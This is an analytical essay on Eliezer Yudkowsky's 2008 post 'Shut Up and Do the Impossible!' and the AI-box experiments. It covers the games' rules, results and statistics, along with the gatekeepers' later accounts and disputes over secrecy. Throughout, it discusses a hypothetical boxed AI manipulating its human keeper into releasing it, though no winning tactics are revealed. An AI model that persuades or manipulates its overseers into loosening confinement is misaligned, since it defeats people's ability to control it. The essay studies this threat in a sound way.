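# Yudkowsky's "Shut up and do the impossible!" and its use of the AI-box experiments

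## The argument of the post and the essays it builds on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published the essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* on the blog Overcoming Bias on 8 October 2008. He argues that people usually call a problem impossible when they merely see no way to solve it, and that a few such problems matter so much that a person should set out to solve them anyway, taking no credit for effort alone. His example is a series of games in which he played an artificial intelligence shut inside a computer and tried to talk another person into letting it out.

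Yudkowsky was then in his late twenties. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the wiki entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he began blogging at Overcoming Bias and later founded the community site LessWrong as an offshoot of it. The 2008 essays are now on LessWrong, along with readers' comments. He had no university degree, and in *Make an Extraordinary Effort* (2008) he complains about people who wanted him to spend ten years getting degrees so that scientists and investors would listen. He expected the decisive work on AI to come from a small, privately funded team. AI researchers kept telling him that the problem he had chosen was impossible.

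That problem was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humans, which is close to what researchers now call an aligned AI. A capable machine will pursue whatever goals it has, so its builders need to get those goals right, and if the machine can rewrite itself, the goals also have to survive the rewriting. Yudkowsky recalls in *On Doing the Impossible* (2008) that he at first ignored the problem altogether because he thought it was obviously impossible, and useless, to deceive a superintelligence about the right course of action.

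Many people Yudkowsky argued with wanted to confine an AI instead of working out what goals to give it. An AI box is a sealed computer that lets the AI inside act on the world only by exchanging text with a person. Yudkowsky usually replied that the person is the weak point, because a superintelligence would persuade its keeper to open the box. His opponents answered that nothing an AI said could move them once they had firmly made up their minds, and the AI-box games began with that disagreement. In each game, one person plays the AI and argues for release, while another, the gatekeeper, wins by refusing until time runs out. Anybody can type "no" for two hours, so winning as the AI looks hopeless, which made it a useful example for the post.

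The essay is the last of five that Yudkowsky wrote in eight days. The first, *Trying to Try*, published on 1 October, is about the difference between aiming to succeed and aiming to have made an effort. The second, *Use the Try Harder, Luke*, imagines an argument on the set of *Star Wars*. The actor playing Luke Skywalker objects to a script in which Luke gives up on raising his sunken spaceship after one attempt, which half worked. *On Doing the Impossible* followed on 6 October and *Make an Extraordinary Effort* on 7 October. LessWrong groups the five essays under the heading "Challenging the Difficult".

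### Four levels of effort

Yudkowsky opens the last essay by ranking approaches to a problem. The lowest is *tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger", the habit of improving on one's past failures instead of humbly confessing them. Someone playing the AI with this attitude who lost a game would study the loss and play the next one better. Yudkowsky grants that this has some value, because a person who asks how, specifically, to do better by skill on the second attempt is no longer merely in awe of the problem. But steady improvement may take a very long time to reach the level required, and some problems allow only one attempt.

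The next term is *isshokenmei*, "make a desperate effort", as if one's own life were at stake. The word once stood for the loyalty that a samurai offered in return for his position. Yudkowsky objects that desperation only makes people push harder along paths they already know. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, he writes that almost anyone can lift more than usual for thirty seconds by sheer will, but that this doesn't help if the thing to lift is a truck. A problem looks impossible because none of the known paths leads to a solution, so pushing harder along them doesn't help. One commenter with experience of Japan wrote that Japanese schoolchildren hear the word from nursery school on, and that a parent who uses it before an exam means little more than "try your best".

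The third level is the extraordinary effort, which means leaving your comfort zone, doing what nobody trained you to do, and going around the system. Yudkowsky ranks it above desperation but thinks it is more dangerous. Someone straining to move a truck may tear a muscle, while someone with a creative scheme for moving it may blow up the truck and bystanders. He considers even this level insufficient because a person can reach it and still lose. He imagines a player who leaves his comfort zone, brainstorms for five minutes, and comes up with wacky ideas, but sees that none is good enough, and the gatekeeper still says no.

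The first three rungs describe how much effort a person puts in. On the fourth, doing the impossible, only the result counts, which for the AI player means getting out of the box. LessWrong's Sequences Rerun, a later community rereading of Yudkowsky's posts, summarized the essay in one line as the point where "you simply shut up and solve the impossible problem". This summary leaves out the difficult part, which is how anyone can act on such an order. Yudkowsky has an imaginary objector point out that a person can't just choose to succeed.

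### From "I see no way" to the intent to solve

Yudkowsky's answer begins in *On Doing the Impossible* by separating two uses of "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof, conditional on stated axioms, that no solution exists. The other means "I can't see any way to do that", and he says that all his own uses had been of this kind. Someone new to a subject can't think of a route to the solution, so they describe the problem itself as impossible. An impossible problem in the essay's sense is therefore one that nobody has proved unsolvable, but that has no visible route to a solution or seems beyond human ability.

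Yudkowsky next argues that a year or five of study can change how such a problem looks, provided the person avoids blind alleys and has the native ability. He offers his own history as evidence. When he first took up AI, he thought in terms of forty-year timescales, planetary computing networks and millions of programmers. In 1998 Brian Atkins, who had just sold a web company, asked him whether a team of reasonable size could build the self-improving AI he had described. Yudkowsky said no, it would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years. A year or two later he believed that a small organisation could make a start through open-source software, and the institute grew out of that belief.

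He adds that the strategy was "entirely wrong", so the story supports little more than the claim that thinking about the problem made it look easier. He also reports that the total amount of work grew, because problems he had ruled out as impossible came back as things to do. In the final essay, he says only that after some years a problem "may come to seem less impossible". His evidence doesn't show that it will turn out to be solvable.

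The closest thing to an estimate of how often seemingly impossible things turn out to be doable comes from a much later source. In *What are your impossible problems?*, Raemon (2025) asked LessWrong readers for examples, and in the discussion he gave a rough tally of his own. When he caught himself flinching from an idea because it felt impossible, it proved "actually pretty impossible" about half the time, and otherwise fairly straightforward once he tried the obvious things. These were all things he actively wanted to do, and he expects that a far smaller share would prove doable in a systematic list of impossible-seeming things. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but even odds would be enough to justify looking again before giving up, which is all this step of the argument needs. People who think something is impossible don't try it, so they don't find out whether they were right.

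Yudkowsky's *Trying to Try* distinguishes aiming to do something from aiming to try. Someone who says "I'm going to flip that switch" means to make a plan that leads to a flipped switch and carry it out, without claiming that the plan is certain to work. Someone who sets out to *try* to flip the switch aims only to have a plan that might flip it. A self-modifying AI should end up planning the same way under either description. People don't, because it is much easier to convince yourself that you have maximised your chances than that you have succeeded. Yudkowsky's example is a person who wants to try to make a million dollars and buys a lottery ticket with the one dollar left over from lunch. That person has tried, and has even done the best possible with the resources at hand.

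Readers pushed back on this at the time. One had tried to become a historian and failed, then succeeded as a mathematician, and thought it would have been dumb to put everything into history. Another, writing as a mechanical engineer, said he tries things to gain information and prepares to learn as much as he can from failure. Both are surely right about ordinary projects and experiments that take little effort. So8res, who later wrote on the same theme, draws a better distinction. He contrasts trying in the sense of taking intelligent, concrete actions with trying in the sense of waiting until enough time has passed to say "well I tried". The second goal is the harmful one, whatever a person calls it.

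Yudkowsky applies the point to the researchers who told him that Friendly AI was impossible. He doubts that they had tried even for the sake of trying. He says that if they had agreed to think for five minutes by the clock, they would still have come up with nothing, because they would have been aiming to have made a defensible attempt.

Yudkowsky asks instead for the intent to solve, meaning that a person aims at the solution itself and doesn't count anything else as being finished. He also asks the person to keep in full view every reason the attempt should fail, because someone who loses sight of those reasons will accept a false solution. In the AI-box game, the reason is that the gatekeeper can always just say no, and any plan has to deal with that. Keeping the obstacle in mind while still demanding a solution produces what he calls "an awful tension", and a good part of the essay is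 about the ways people get rid of it.

One escape is to seize on a bad solution. After news of Yudkowsky's AI-box wins spread, people announced that he must have just used some tactic that a gatekeeper would fairly obviously refuse. He thinks they were working too hard to convince themselves that the problem had never been impossible. Another escape is faith in success. People who talk themselves into high confidence may hardly exert themselves, or they may make one desperate push, trusting that the universe is fair enough to reward it, and then lose. Yudkowsky also rejects settling for an uncertain chance, which lets people at least be sure of having tried.

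Yudkowsky comes closest to offering a method in a parenthetical remark that people who can pin down precisely what makes a problem impossible are "often close to a solution". Raemon has been turning this rule into an exercise. Jay Bailey, one of the readers who answered a question Raemon posed, had listed reliably working sixty-hour weeks as impossible. Asked what exactly was impossible about it, he first changed "impossible" to "hard", since there were things he had not tried. Pressed further, he found two obstacles. Starting a task outside an office took a lot of willpower, which the right office might fix, but days of ten hours or more tended to give him headaches, which an office would not fix. He still expected to fail. His wish to become a top mathematician fared worse, because more talented people could also use every method of improvement he could think of. In both cases the rule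 helped him find the obstacle, but neither Yudkowsky nor Raemon has counted how often people who get that far are close to a solution.

### Intending without expecting

Yudkowsky forbids inflating the odds, even by "one iota". He also writes that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. These two claims are in tension. Someone who honestly estimates a two per cent chance of success believes, in any ordinary sense, that she will fail, so it seems she must either inflate her estimate or accept the lower standard.

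Much of the conflict goes away if she separates the estimate from the goal. A goalkeeper facing a penalty knows that most penalties go in, but still intends to save this one. The estimate helps her decide whether to make the attempt. Suppose the attempt uses up 10 units of whatever she cares about and success is worth 1,000. A two per cent chance of success is then worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is more than 10, so she should go ahead. Her goal determines when she may stop. If she intends only to have tried, she may stop after an honest day's work, but if she intends to solve the problem, she may stop only when she has a solution that survives checking. She can follow that second rule without believing that her chance of success is above two per cent.

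On this reading the advice is coherent, provided that "believe that you will fail" means a conviction that ends the search early, rather than a low estimate of the chance of success. Yudkowsky describes the right state as being certain of neither losing nor winning, which fits this interpretation well enough.

The remaining claim is about psychology, and Yudkowsky supports it only with introspection. It isn't obvious that people can hold a low estimate of their chances for years without their standards slipping. In the comments on *Trying to Try*, one reader worried that saying "I will do X" without a high probability of success feels like dishonest overconfidence. Another answered that the body lives up to what a person tells it, so a runner should tell himself he is strong and fast. Yudkowsky rules out that kind of self-persuasion a week later, though many athletes would side with the runner.

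The stopping rule also has a drawback. If a search can end only with a solution and none exists, it will go on forever. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in *On Doing the Impossible*, where he compares the years of one's life to gambling chips and advises most people to stick to the possible. He also calls learning when to lose hope an important skill, but he doesn't explain how to tell when to do so.

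A proof can settle whether a problem is impossible. One commenter under the final essay gave the classic example of dividing any given angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. Starting from a length of 1, these tools can construct only lengths that can be calculated using arithmetic and square roots. Each new square root at most doubles the degree of the numbers involved, so any constructible length is the root of an irreducible polynomial (one that does not factor over the rational numbers) whose degree is a power of two. Trisecting a 60° angle would require constructing the length *x* = cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, with θ = 20°, gives 8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0. This cubic has no rational root, so it doesn't factor. The degree of *x* is therefore three, which is not a power of two, so the construction is impossible. Intending to solve the problem can't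 help here, and Yudkowsky's advice doesn't apply. He says the same of perpetual motion machines made of gears.

But Pierre Wantzel published this proof only in 1837. Geometers had by then worked on the problem for some two thousand years, and throughout that time it was impossible in the essay's sense, because they could see no way to solve it and had no proof that it couldn't be solved. The essay's advice would have applied to them in full, and everyone who followed it would have failed to solve the problem as set. Yudkowsky says that long study can change how a problem looks, and in this case it did so by showing that the problem had no solution.

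The case also illustrates his parenthetical rule well. The proof depends on which tools are allowed, and stating exactly why the construction fails shows which condition to relax. For example, a straightedge with two marks on it can be used to trisect any angle.

### Is it only "very hard" under another name?

The word "impossible" may seem to be there just for effect if the advice covers only problems that nobody has proved impossible. One commenter asked what the category adds to "very hard", and remarked that "Shut up and do the very hard" doesn't have quite the same ring. The person who replied partly agreed, but said the advice is for things that seem impossible and might actually *be* impossible, where nobody can prove it and the risk is worth taking.

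That seems right. Calling a problem very hard suggests that a solution exists and that enough work will find it. Trisection had no solution, though nobody could tell in 1700, so "very hard" was the wrong description. A reader answering Raemon drew the same distinction: learning the mandolin is very hard, but daily practice reliably brings a person closer, whereas no amount of daily persistence makes it nearly certain that someone will earn a full-time living from feature films.

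The dispute came up again under Raemon's *What are the skills for communicating “impossible problems can be defeated”*. A critic objected that the claim is true only if one warps the plain English meaning of “impossible”, and that people do this because it makes them sound impressive. Raemon, drawing on workshops where he sets physics puzzles, replied that the words “hard” and “impossible” set off different habits. When he asks people to list why a task is hard and then why it is impossible, he gets fairly different lists, which lead to different solutions. His students who decide that a puzzle is impossible spend their effort repeating why, and almost none on how they could have solved it anyway.

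The same critic also complained that in the final essay Yudkowsky "doesn't describe any specific cognitive procedures he employed". This complaint is harder to answer than the first, and it is accurate except for the one parenthetical rule. Yudkowsky tells readers what frame of mind to adopt and which escapes to refuse, but not what steps took him from seeing no route to winning. He also admits that the AI-box game "never did seem like an impossible problem" to him, so even his worked example doesn't show him doing something that had seemed impossible to him.

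## The five AI-box games Yudkowsky played

Yudkowsky meant the games to settle whether words alone could persuade a gatekeeper who had resolved to keep the AI in its box. In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to the email list SL4, Yudkowsky (2002) granted that a box might hold an AI less clever than a human. His claim was about a transhuman AI, meaning one that thinks better and faster than any human. He proposed a test to people who felt sure that even such an AI couldn't persuade them. The test would last at least two hours in a private chat channel, and a gatekeeper who held out would receive $10.

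No human can play a transhuman AI properly, so the AI player's wins are stronger evidence than the losses. If an ordinary person can talk a determined gatekeeper into opening the box, a much cleverer AI should find it easier, which counts against the gatekeeper's claim. A loss shows only that one human failed once.

Years later, in the comments under *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky mentioned that he also had a private motive. He thought he had an ability that his ethics kept him from using in real life, and he wanted to know whether he was making a real sacrifice or overestimating himself.

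### The rules

In the first two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol after the second game, as a guide for anyone who wanted to run more.

Under Yudkowsky's online protocol, the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Getting the gatekeeper to type "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count. Indirect escapes don't count either, so a gatekeeper can accept a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology device or grant a limited internet connection without losing the game, even though doing so with a real AI might well mean losing control of it. The AI can promise the gatekeeper anything within the story, but the person playing it can't offer the other person $100 or hire thugs to threaten them.

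The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character to do so, but must stay and talk for the agreed minimum time. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky quotes a forum poster who boasted that he could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages, which would breach the written protocol. The gatekeeper also can't escape the conversation by demanding something the AI player has no way to produce. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both must treat it as real. The AI player also reports the results of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's source code, though the gatekeeper may ignore those results. The gatekeeper must decide alone, without consulting anyone.

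The AI player doesn't have to follow the usual ethics of argument and may lie. Michael Wiik, a member of the list, called the whole thing ridiculous because the AI player could already be lying when agreeing to the protocol. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that the gatekeeper makes the final decision on what breaks the rules, and that only the gatekeeper can announce a release. The AI player therefore can't win by cheating without the gatekeeper's consent, and Yudkowsky wrote that "if you can get consent, that shows something in itself".

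When Anders Sandberg, another list member, thought of trying the AI-box experiment with his gaming group, Yudkowsky asked him to label any result as role-playing. Yudkowsky explained that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas in his experiment, finding that the AI player had no chance at all would have been a perfectly good answer.

Yudkowsky says he voluntarily kept to the AI player's half of the protocol in both early games, and wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half too. Perhaps one of the gatekeepers did something the later rules forbid, though he doesn't say so. The written restrictions on gatekeepers can't explain his first two wins, because he hadn't written them yet.

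### The results

| Gatekeeper | Date | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10, payable to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released the AI |
| David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20, on the same terms | Released the AI after about four hours |
| Carl Shulman | Between July 2002 and October 2008 | Thousands of dollars, offered by the gatekeeper | Released the AI |
| Russell Wallace | The same period | Thousands of dollars, offered by the gatekeeper | Kept the AI in |
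| D. Alex | The same period | Thousands of dollars, offered by the gatekeeper | Kept the AI in |

Russell played the first game, so he had no example to learn from, but McFadzean had Russell's. According to Yudkowsky, McFadzean was better known in the community, remembered that Russell had let the AI out, and objected that this wasn't a proof. Yudkowsky asked McFadzean whether he believed that even a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him. McFadzean thought about it seriously and said he couldn't imagine anything it could say that would, so they made a bet.

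McFadzean's game ran well past the two-hour minimum, which is only how long a gatekeeper has to listen. When Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the list, marvelled that people who seemed firmly committed could change their minds in just two hours, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that McFadzean had taken around four hours in total. McFadzean could have logged off after two hours and collected his $20, so he can't have been playing simply to wait out the minimum.

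The gatekeepers had said they were firmly committed, but Finney (2002) also asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that other people question a gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how strong the commitment was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time. He doesn't mention any such questioning in his account of the later games, so the gatekeepers' own word is almost the only evidence of their commitment.

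In 2002 Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing as a way to contain a transhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine how one would persuade them. This makes sense given the purpose of the games, because a single release disproves a player's claim that no words could move them, but shows much less if the player never made that claim.

The last three games departed from this policy. People had begun offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars, typically $5,000, if he could get them to let him out. He writes in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that they didn't seem sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail and "were just curious", but he was tempted by the money. He checked that they could afford to lose it, then won one game and lost two.

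Russell and McFadzean each gave up a small payment by opening the box, while the later gatekeepers had to pay a large sum if they opened it. The 2002 protocol has the AI player pay a successful gatekeeper. It mentions an even bet as a possible harder version and remarks that it is hard to see why the AI player would need a larger handicap, but a gatekeeper with $5,000 to lose is a larger one.

The rules page still lists two wins in two games, which is better than Yudkowsky's real record. He never added the last three games and says he never got around to it. One reader of the 2008 post, who had been about to offer him $2,000 against $100, remarked that he had known only about the successes. Like the later gatekeepers, this reader did not dispute the original claim. He thought a real transhuman AI could very probably convince him, and doubted only that Yudkowsky could.

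### What the gatekeepers said afterwards

Wallace commented on the post. He couldn't discuss specifics, but he said that both players had followed the letter and spirit of the rules, without unfair tricks. When asked whether he had ever seriously considered opening the box, he said he had treated it as a real question throughout, but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

Another commenter suspected that Yudkowsky would lose more often if gatekeepers stood to lose thousands of dollars. Wallace didn't accept that the stakes explained his own game. He wrote that he wouldn't have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than finding out what would happen. Once the game began, he had no attention to spare for the money. He said he was so immersed that, in an earthquake, he would probably have worked it into the scene before leaving the keyboard.

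Wallace also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's description of the later gatekeepers very well. In the same discussion, he said he believed that no possible entity could persuade him to do arbitrary things over a chat channel if it had only ordinary sources of information about him. He made an exception for an AI with a copy of his mind to experiment on. That is close to the conviction Yudkowsky had originally required, but Wallace wrote this after winning and may have been less sure beforehand.

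Shulman, a researcher on AI risk and the only one of the three to let the AI out, gave a different explanation in a 2013 discussion on LessWrong. He had meant to be indifferent to the stakes in his game because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status. He told Yudkowsky that winning their game had made him overconfident and had led him to accept the other big challenges and lose them. Yudkowsky had conceded in the same discussion that games with higher stakes were hard. But he thought that if someone offered enough to make him play again, he would have a decent chance against a gatekeeper who believed they could contain a superhuman AI. He had never played that version, and Shulman expected him to lose it.

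After opening the box, Shulman still supported some forms of confinement for advanced AI. He considered them cheap and potentially helpful, especially for systems only modestly smarter than people. He thought the game was fun and provided a bit of evidence.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped

Yudkowsky writes that he stopped playing because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He had "put forth a desperate effort, and lost anyway", and this wrecked him for that day and the next. He calls himself a sore loser and says this is one of the things that keep him working on impossible problems.

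He added an ethical reason in the comments, after seeing how many readers assumed that he had no ethics. Going all-out against someone meant practising abilities he didn't think he should. He had been pleased with his clever way to do this ethically, but then it occurred to him that the other players probably didn't understand what they had agreed to, so "there wasn't really informed consent".

The protocol states plainly that the AI player may use any means of persuasion, so gatekeepers who read it were warned. But it can't convey what several hours of such persuasion are like, which seems to be what worried Yudkowsky. Wallace's cheerful comments give no sign that he felt wronged, though he was one of the two gatekeepers who won.

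### What five games can establish

Yudkowsky describes the results on the rules page as "strictly anecdotal evidence". One anecdote may be enough to settle the original dispute, because McFadzean claimed that nothing could persuade him to open the box. If he then opened it in earnest, he was wrong, regardless of how the other games went. Five games are far too few to show how good Yudkowsky was at persuading people to open the box.

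Yudkowsky won three of the five games, or 60 per cent. Suppose that he had the same chance *p* of winning each game, and that no game affected another. The standard exact method for a 95 per cent interval excludes values of *p* that would give him less than a 2.5 per cent chance of doing at least this well, or of doing no better than this. His chance of winning at least three games is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵, which is 2.5 per cent when *p* is 0.147. His chance of winning three or fewer is 2.5 per cent when *p* is 0.947. The interval therefore runs from roughly 15 to 95 per cent, so the record is compatible with his usually losing or almost always winning.

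This calculation assumes that Yudkowsky had planned to play five games, but he stopped because he was losing. If he had planned to stop at his second loss, the lower end of the interval would rise to about 19 per cent and the upper end would not change, so the assumption makes little difference.

Yudkowsky won both of the games played for small stakes but only one of the three played for large stakes. If the stakes had no effect, the two losses were equally likely to fall on any pair of the five games. Three of the ten possible pairs consist entirely of high-stakes games, so both losses would fall there by chance 30 per cent of the time. If he had lost all three high-stakes games, the chance of that pattern would still have been 10 per cent. With so few games, no result could have met the usual 5 per cent standard.

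Shulman's explanation does slightly better. If he, like Russell and McFadzean, was a gatekeeper who didn't care about the money, then Yudkowsky won all three games against indifferent opponents and lost both against motivated ones. Chance would produce that split one time in ten. But Shulman grouped the gatekeepers after he knew the results, and Wallace, whom he counts as motivated, says he wasn't thinking about the money.

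More games run this way couldn't have isolated the effect of money, because the type of gatekeeper changed along with the stake. The early gatekeepers were defending a position they had taken in public, while the later ones mostly wanted to see what would happen. The later ones also knew that at least two people had already opened the box. Shulman's guess is plausible, and it would be the natural thing to test first if anyone reran the games with the same sort of gatekeeper at different stakes.

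### How well the example fits the lesson

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the game is an easy example, calling it "the least impossible impossibility" he had ever accomplished. He asks readers who find it merely interesting to imagine being the forum posters who found it baffling. Some of those posters suspected the game was faked even though they had been told it had happened.

The example works well for the posters, who couldn't think of anything that would make them open the box and concluded that nothing could. Yudkowsky thinks that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, they just haven't found one yet. If the releases were genuine, the posters had mistaken the limits of their own imagination for a fact about the world, and he thinks people usually make this mistake when they call a problem impossible.

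The advice to "shut up and do the impossible" is meant for a person who sees no way to solve a problem, intends to solve it anyway, and then finds a way. The AI-box game never seemed impossible to Yudkowsky, who went in believing that there were ways to win and that he might be good at finding them. His wins are evidence of skill and confidence, but they provide little evidence about whether intending to solve a problem helps someone who has neither.

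Yudkowsky says he put a "desperate effort" into the games he lost, which is two levels below doing the impossible on his own scale. He may have lost because he slipped to a lower level, but the losses alone don't show which level he had reached. The intent to win sets the top level apart, and he warns that a person who has it can still lose. Testing whether the attitude improves the odds would require recording a player's attitude before the game and comparing it with the result, which nobody did. Yudkowsky also may not have meant "desperate" so strictly, since elsewhere in the post he treats desperation as part of the highest level too, something a person loses by settling for an uncertain chance.

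Yudkowsky has revealed only that his method involved "no super-clever special trick" and that he "just did it the hard way". He uses this to support a more modest point, that people who set out to do the impossible shouldn't expect an easy way out. One game lasted four hours, which is at least consistent with that.

The games best illustrate the essay's warning. Yudkowsky tells readers from experience to save this kind of effort for very special occasions, because they can lose and it will hurt. He also stopped without a solution, although the intent to solve is supposed to rule that out, because he decided that winning wasn't worth what it was doing to him or might be doing to the people he played against. That was probably the right decision, but the essay gives no rule for when to stop.

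## What secret games can show, and what open evidence adds

Only the players know what they said in the five games. In July 2002, a member of the SL4 list writing as Zero Powers asked whether the others could now read the conversations. Yudkowsky replied that they were still secret and that this was "part of the point". He didn't want everyone reading a transcript and announcing that it wouldn't have convinced them. He thought advocates of boxing would find it harder to convince themselves they were safe if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else knowing "the human root password".

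Yudkowsky's written protocol forbids either player from ever revealing anything about the experiment except the outcome, unless both agree. He mentions privacy as a further benefit, because the AI player needn't worry about being embarrassed for using trickery, or the gatekeeper for being obstinate.

Yudkowsky gave his one hint on the forum Hacker News, where he felt obliged to say something after a topic called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky" reached the front page. He said he had won the hard way, without any special trick. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* he adds that he didn't bribe the other player.

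Yudkowsky is probably right about how people would read a transcript. It would show what persuaded Nathan Russell, and a reader who found it unconvincing would learn little about what might persuade them. But if persuasion depends that much on the person, Russell's decision to open the box is also weak evidence about whether anyone else would. And a sceptic who read the transcript and thought Russell had given in too easily might be right.

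### Two objections to the secrecy

Ron Garret, a commenter on the 2008 post, wrote that he defied the data, because the only evidence of a win was the gatekeeper's own statement, which Yudkowsky could have arranged. In Garret's scenario, the AI player sends the gatekeeper $500 through PayPal and promises another $500 for announcing a release. Garret thought this was overwhelmingly the more probable explanation "from a strictly Bayesian point of view".

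Under Bayes' rule, the odds of one explanation over another, given some evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of how probable each explanation made that evidence. An honest gatekeeper who opened the box would announce it, and so would a bribed one, so the ratio is about 1 and the announcement alone leaves the odds where they were. Anyone who already thought fraud was likely can go on thinking so, but the announcement gives them no new reason to.

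The other evidence suggests that Yudkowsky reported the games honestly. He reported two losses, which he would have had little reason to do if he were buying wins. Carl Shulman, who had let him out, later told him in public that he was overconfident and would lose against a motivated opponent. A paid accomplice would be unlikely to volunteer that. Garret also asked how anyone could know that Yudkowsky hadn't invented Russell Wallace. Wallace pointed out that he hadn't let the AI out. Another commenter found traces of Nathan Russell elsewhere on the internet after a five-minute search, and added that Yudkowsky would have needed to keep up any invented gatekeepers for a long time before and after the games.

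None of this is proof, and Garret was right that secret data can't settle an accusation of fraud. The 2002 page recommends that players publish the agreement and the stake beforehand and that the loser announce the result. That stops either player from falsely claiming a win, but two players could still agree to report a false result.

Silas Barta raised a problem that remains even if everyone was honest. Under the rules, a gatekeeper who opens the box knowingly gives up money and looks gullible. Barta thought a gatekeeper would do this only for some reason outside the story, or because they felt obliged to decide as a person in the story would. The rules don't specify which basis the gatekeeper should use, so he called the test "ill-defined" and said this was why he wanted to see a transcript. Wallace's assurance that there had been no cheap tricks didn't help, because Barta didn't know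 what Wallace would count as one.

This is the better objection. The protocol bans real payments and lets the gatekeeper drop out of character, but a gatekeeper could still open the box because, for instance, a surprising result would get people to take AI risk seriously. That release would be honest under the rules, but we would learn almost nothing from it about a real AI. One commenter replied that a gatekeeper who believes in boxing would hardly want to convince the public that boxing fails. The reply is fair for Russell and David McFadzean but weaker for Shulman, because Yudkowsky didn't think his later opponents were sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail.

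A trusted third party could answer most of both objections without publishing the chat log, by reading it and reporting only a few facts, such as whether the AI player paid a bribe and whether the gatekeeper let the AI out to publicise AI safety. One reader suggested this in the discussion under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a much later account by a player called Datawitch. Yudkowsky's page already mentions a third-party judge, but only for a variant in which the AI player can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan horse.

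Publishing the full logs would change the game. Datawitch said things they wouldn't want on a public forum, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently if they hadn't expected privacy. Another reader pointed out that a gatekeeper who knows the log will appear online has a huge incentive not to become known as the sucker who opened the box. In 2013 a would-be gatekeeper offered to play anyone willing to release the logs, and said that every AI player so far had backed out.

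### What a release or a refusal proves

Suppose that every release was honest. How much follows depends on which of two claims is in dispute.

A single honest release is enough to disprove McFadzean's claim that nothing could persuade him, but other people can still make the same claim about themselves.

The opposing claim is that a transhuman AI could persuade anyone: for every gatekeeper, some series of messages would get the box opened, and the AI could find it. A human player who wins has found such a series for one person, while a player who loses has tested only the messages they typed. Refuting the claim would require showing that every possible series of messages fails on some particular person, which no number of games can do.

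So the games could prove a confident gatekeeper wrong, but could never refute the claim about transhuman AI. The AI player's losses still matter a little. If ordinary people usually won as the AI, it would be hard to doubt that something much cleverer could win too. If they nearly always lose, the claim depends on how much more persuasive a transhuman AI would be than a person, which the games don't measure.

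Gatekeepers also know that there is no AI. One of Datawitch's readers asked how typing the release phrase to a housemate could reveal anything about what Datawitch would do with a dangerous superintelligence. Datawitch agreed that the stakes were lower, but replied that the AI player's task was also harder, because the gatekeeper had to hold out for two hours rather than as a full-time job, only a voluntary release counted, and the player wasn't superintelligent. Datawitch didn't claim that these differences cancel out, and there's no obvious reason why they should. McFadzean's release refutes what he said about a transhuman AI only if he acted in the game as he would have with a real AI.

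A safety engineer doesn't need either claim to be fully true. One commenter on the 2008 post pointed out that the human safeguards have to fail only once. If a gatekeeper has a 1 per cent chance of giving in during any one conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that the AI is still in the box after 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. That calculation depends on how often gatekeepers give in.

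### Games played by other people

On 9 October 2008, the day after the post, Yudkowsky opened a thread to match new players. He had plenty of volunteers to play the gatekeeper but very few to play the AI. He asked everyone to announce each game and its stake before playing, so that readers would have "some notion of the statistics". If people had done this for the next fifteen years, there might now be a usable win rate.

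Garret was among those who volunteered to play the AI. While preparing, he assumed that he needed secrecy to succeed, and he had an idea that he thought would stop working if he explained it. He admitted that he knew from experience how annoying such caginess was. He lost, and reported that he had put up a good fight. Someone reminded him that the whole point of the post was to let go of "put up a good fight."

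The best-known later player is Tuxedage, who lost as the AI in January 2013. Tuxedage won the next two games, the first as the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and the second as the AI against SoundLogic. The title of *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* makes both wins sound like escapes. At the end of December 2013, Tuxedage gave an overall record of three wins and three losses, which seems to cover only the games played as the AI.

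Tuxedage played under different rules than Yudkowsky's. He forbade gatekeepers from multitasking or giving one-letter replies, which he thought the original rules allowed. Gatekeepers also paid him, the reverse of the 2002 arrangement. He received $20 for playing SoundLogic, with $40 more if he won, and later asked for $300 a game plus $450 for a win. People who pay that much to be a gatekeeper probably want to find out how it's done, as Shulman did.

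Datawitch was certain of winning but opened the box after playing a housemate called Ra for about four hours. They played for no money and didn't announce the game publicly, although Datawitch told a few friends and agreed beforehand to write about it. In another later game, also for no money, Double played the AI against DaemonicSigil and eventually forfeited.

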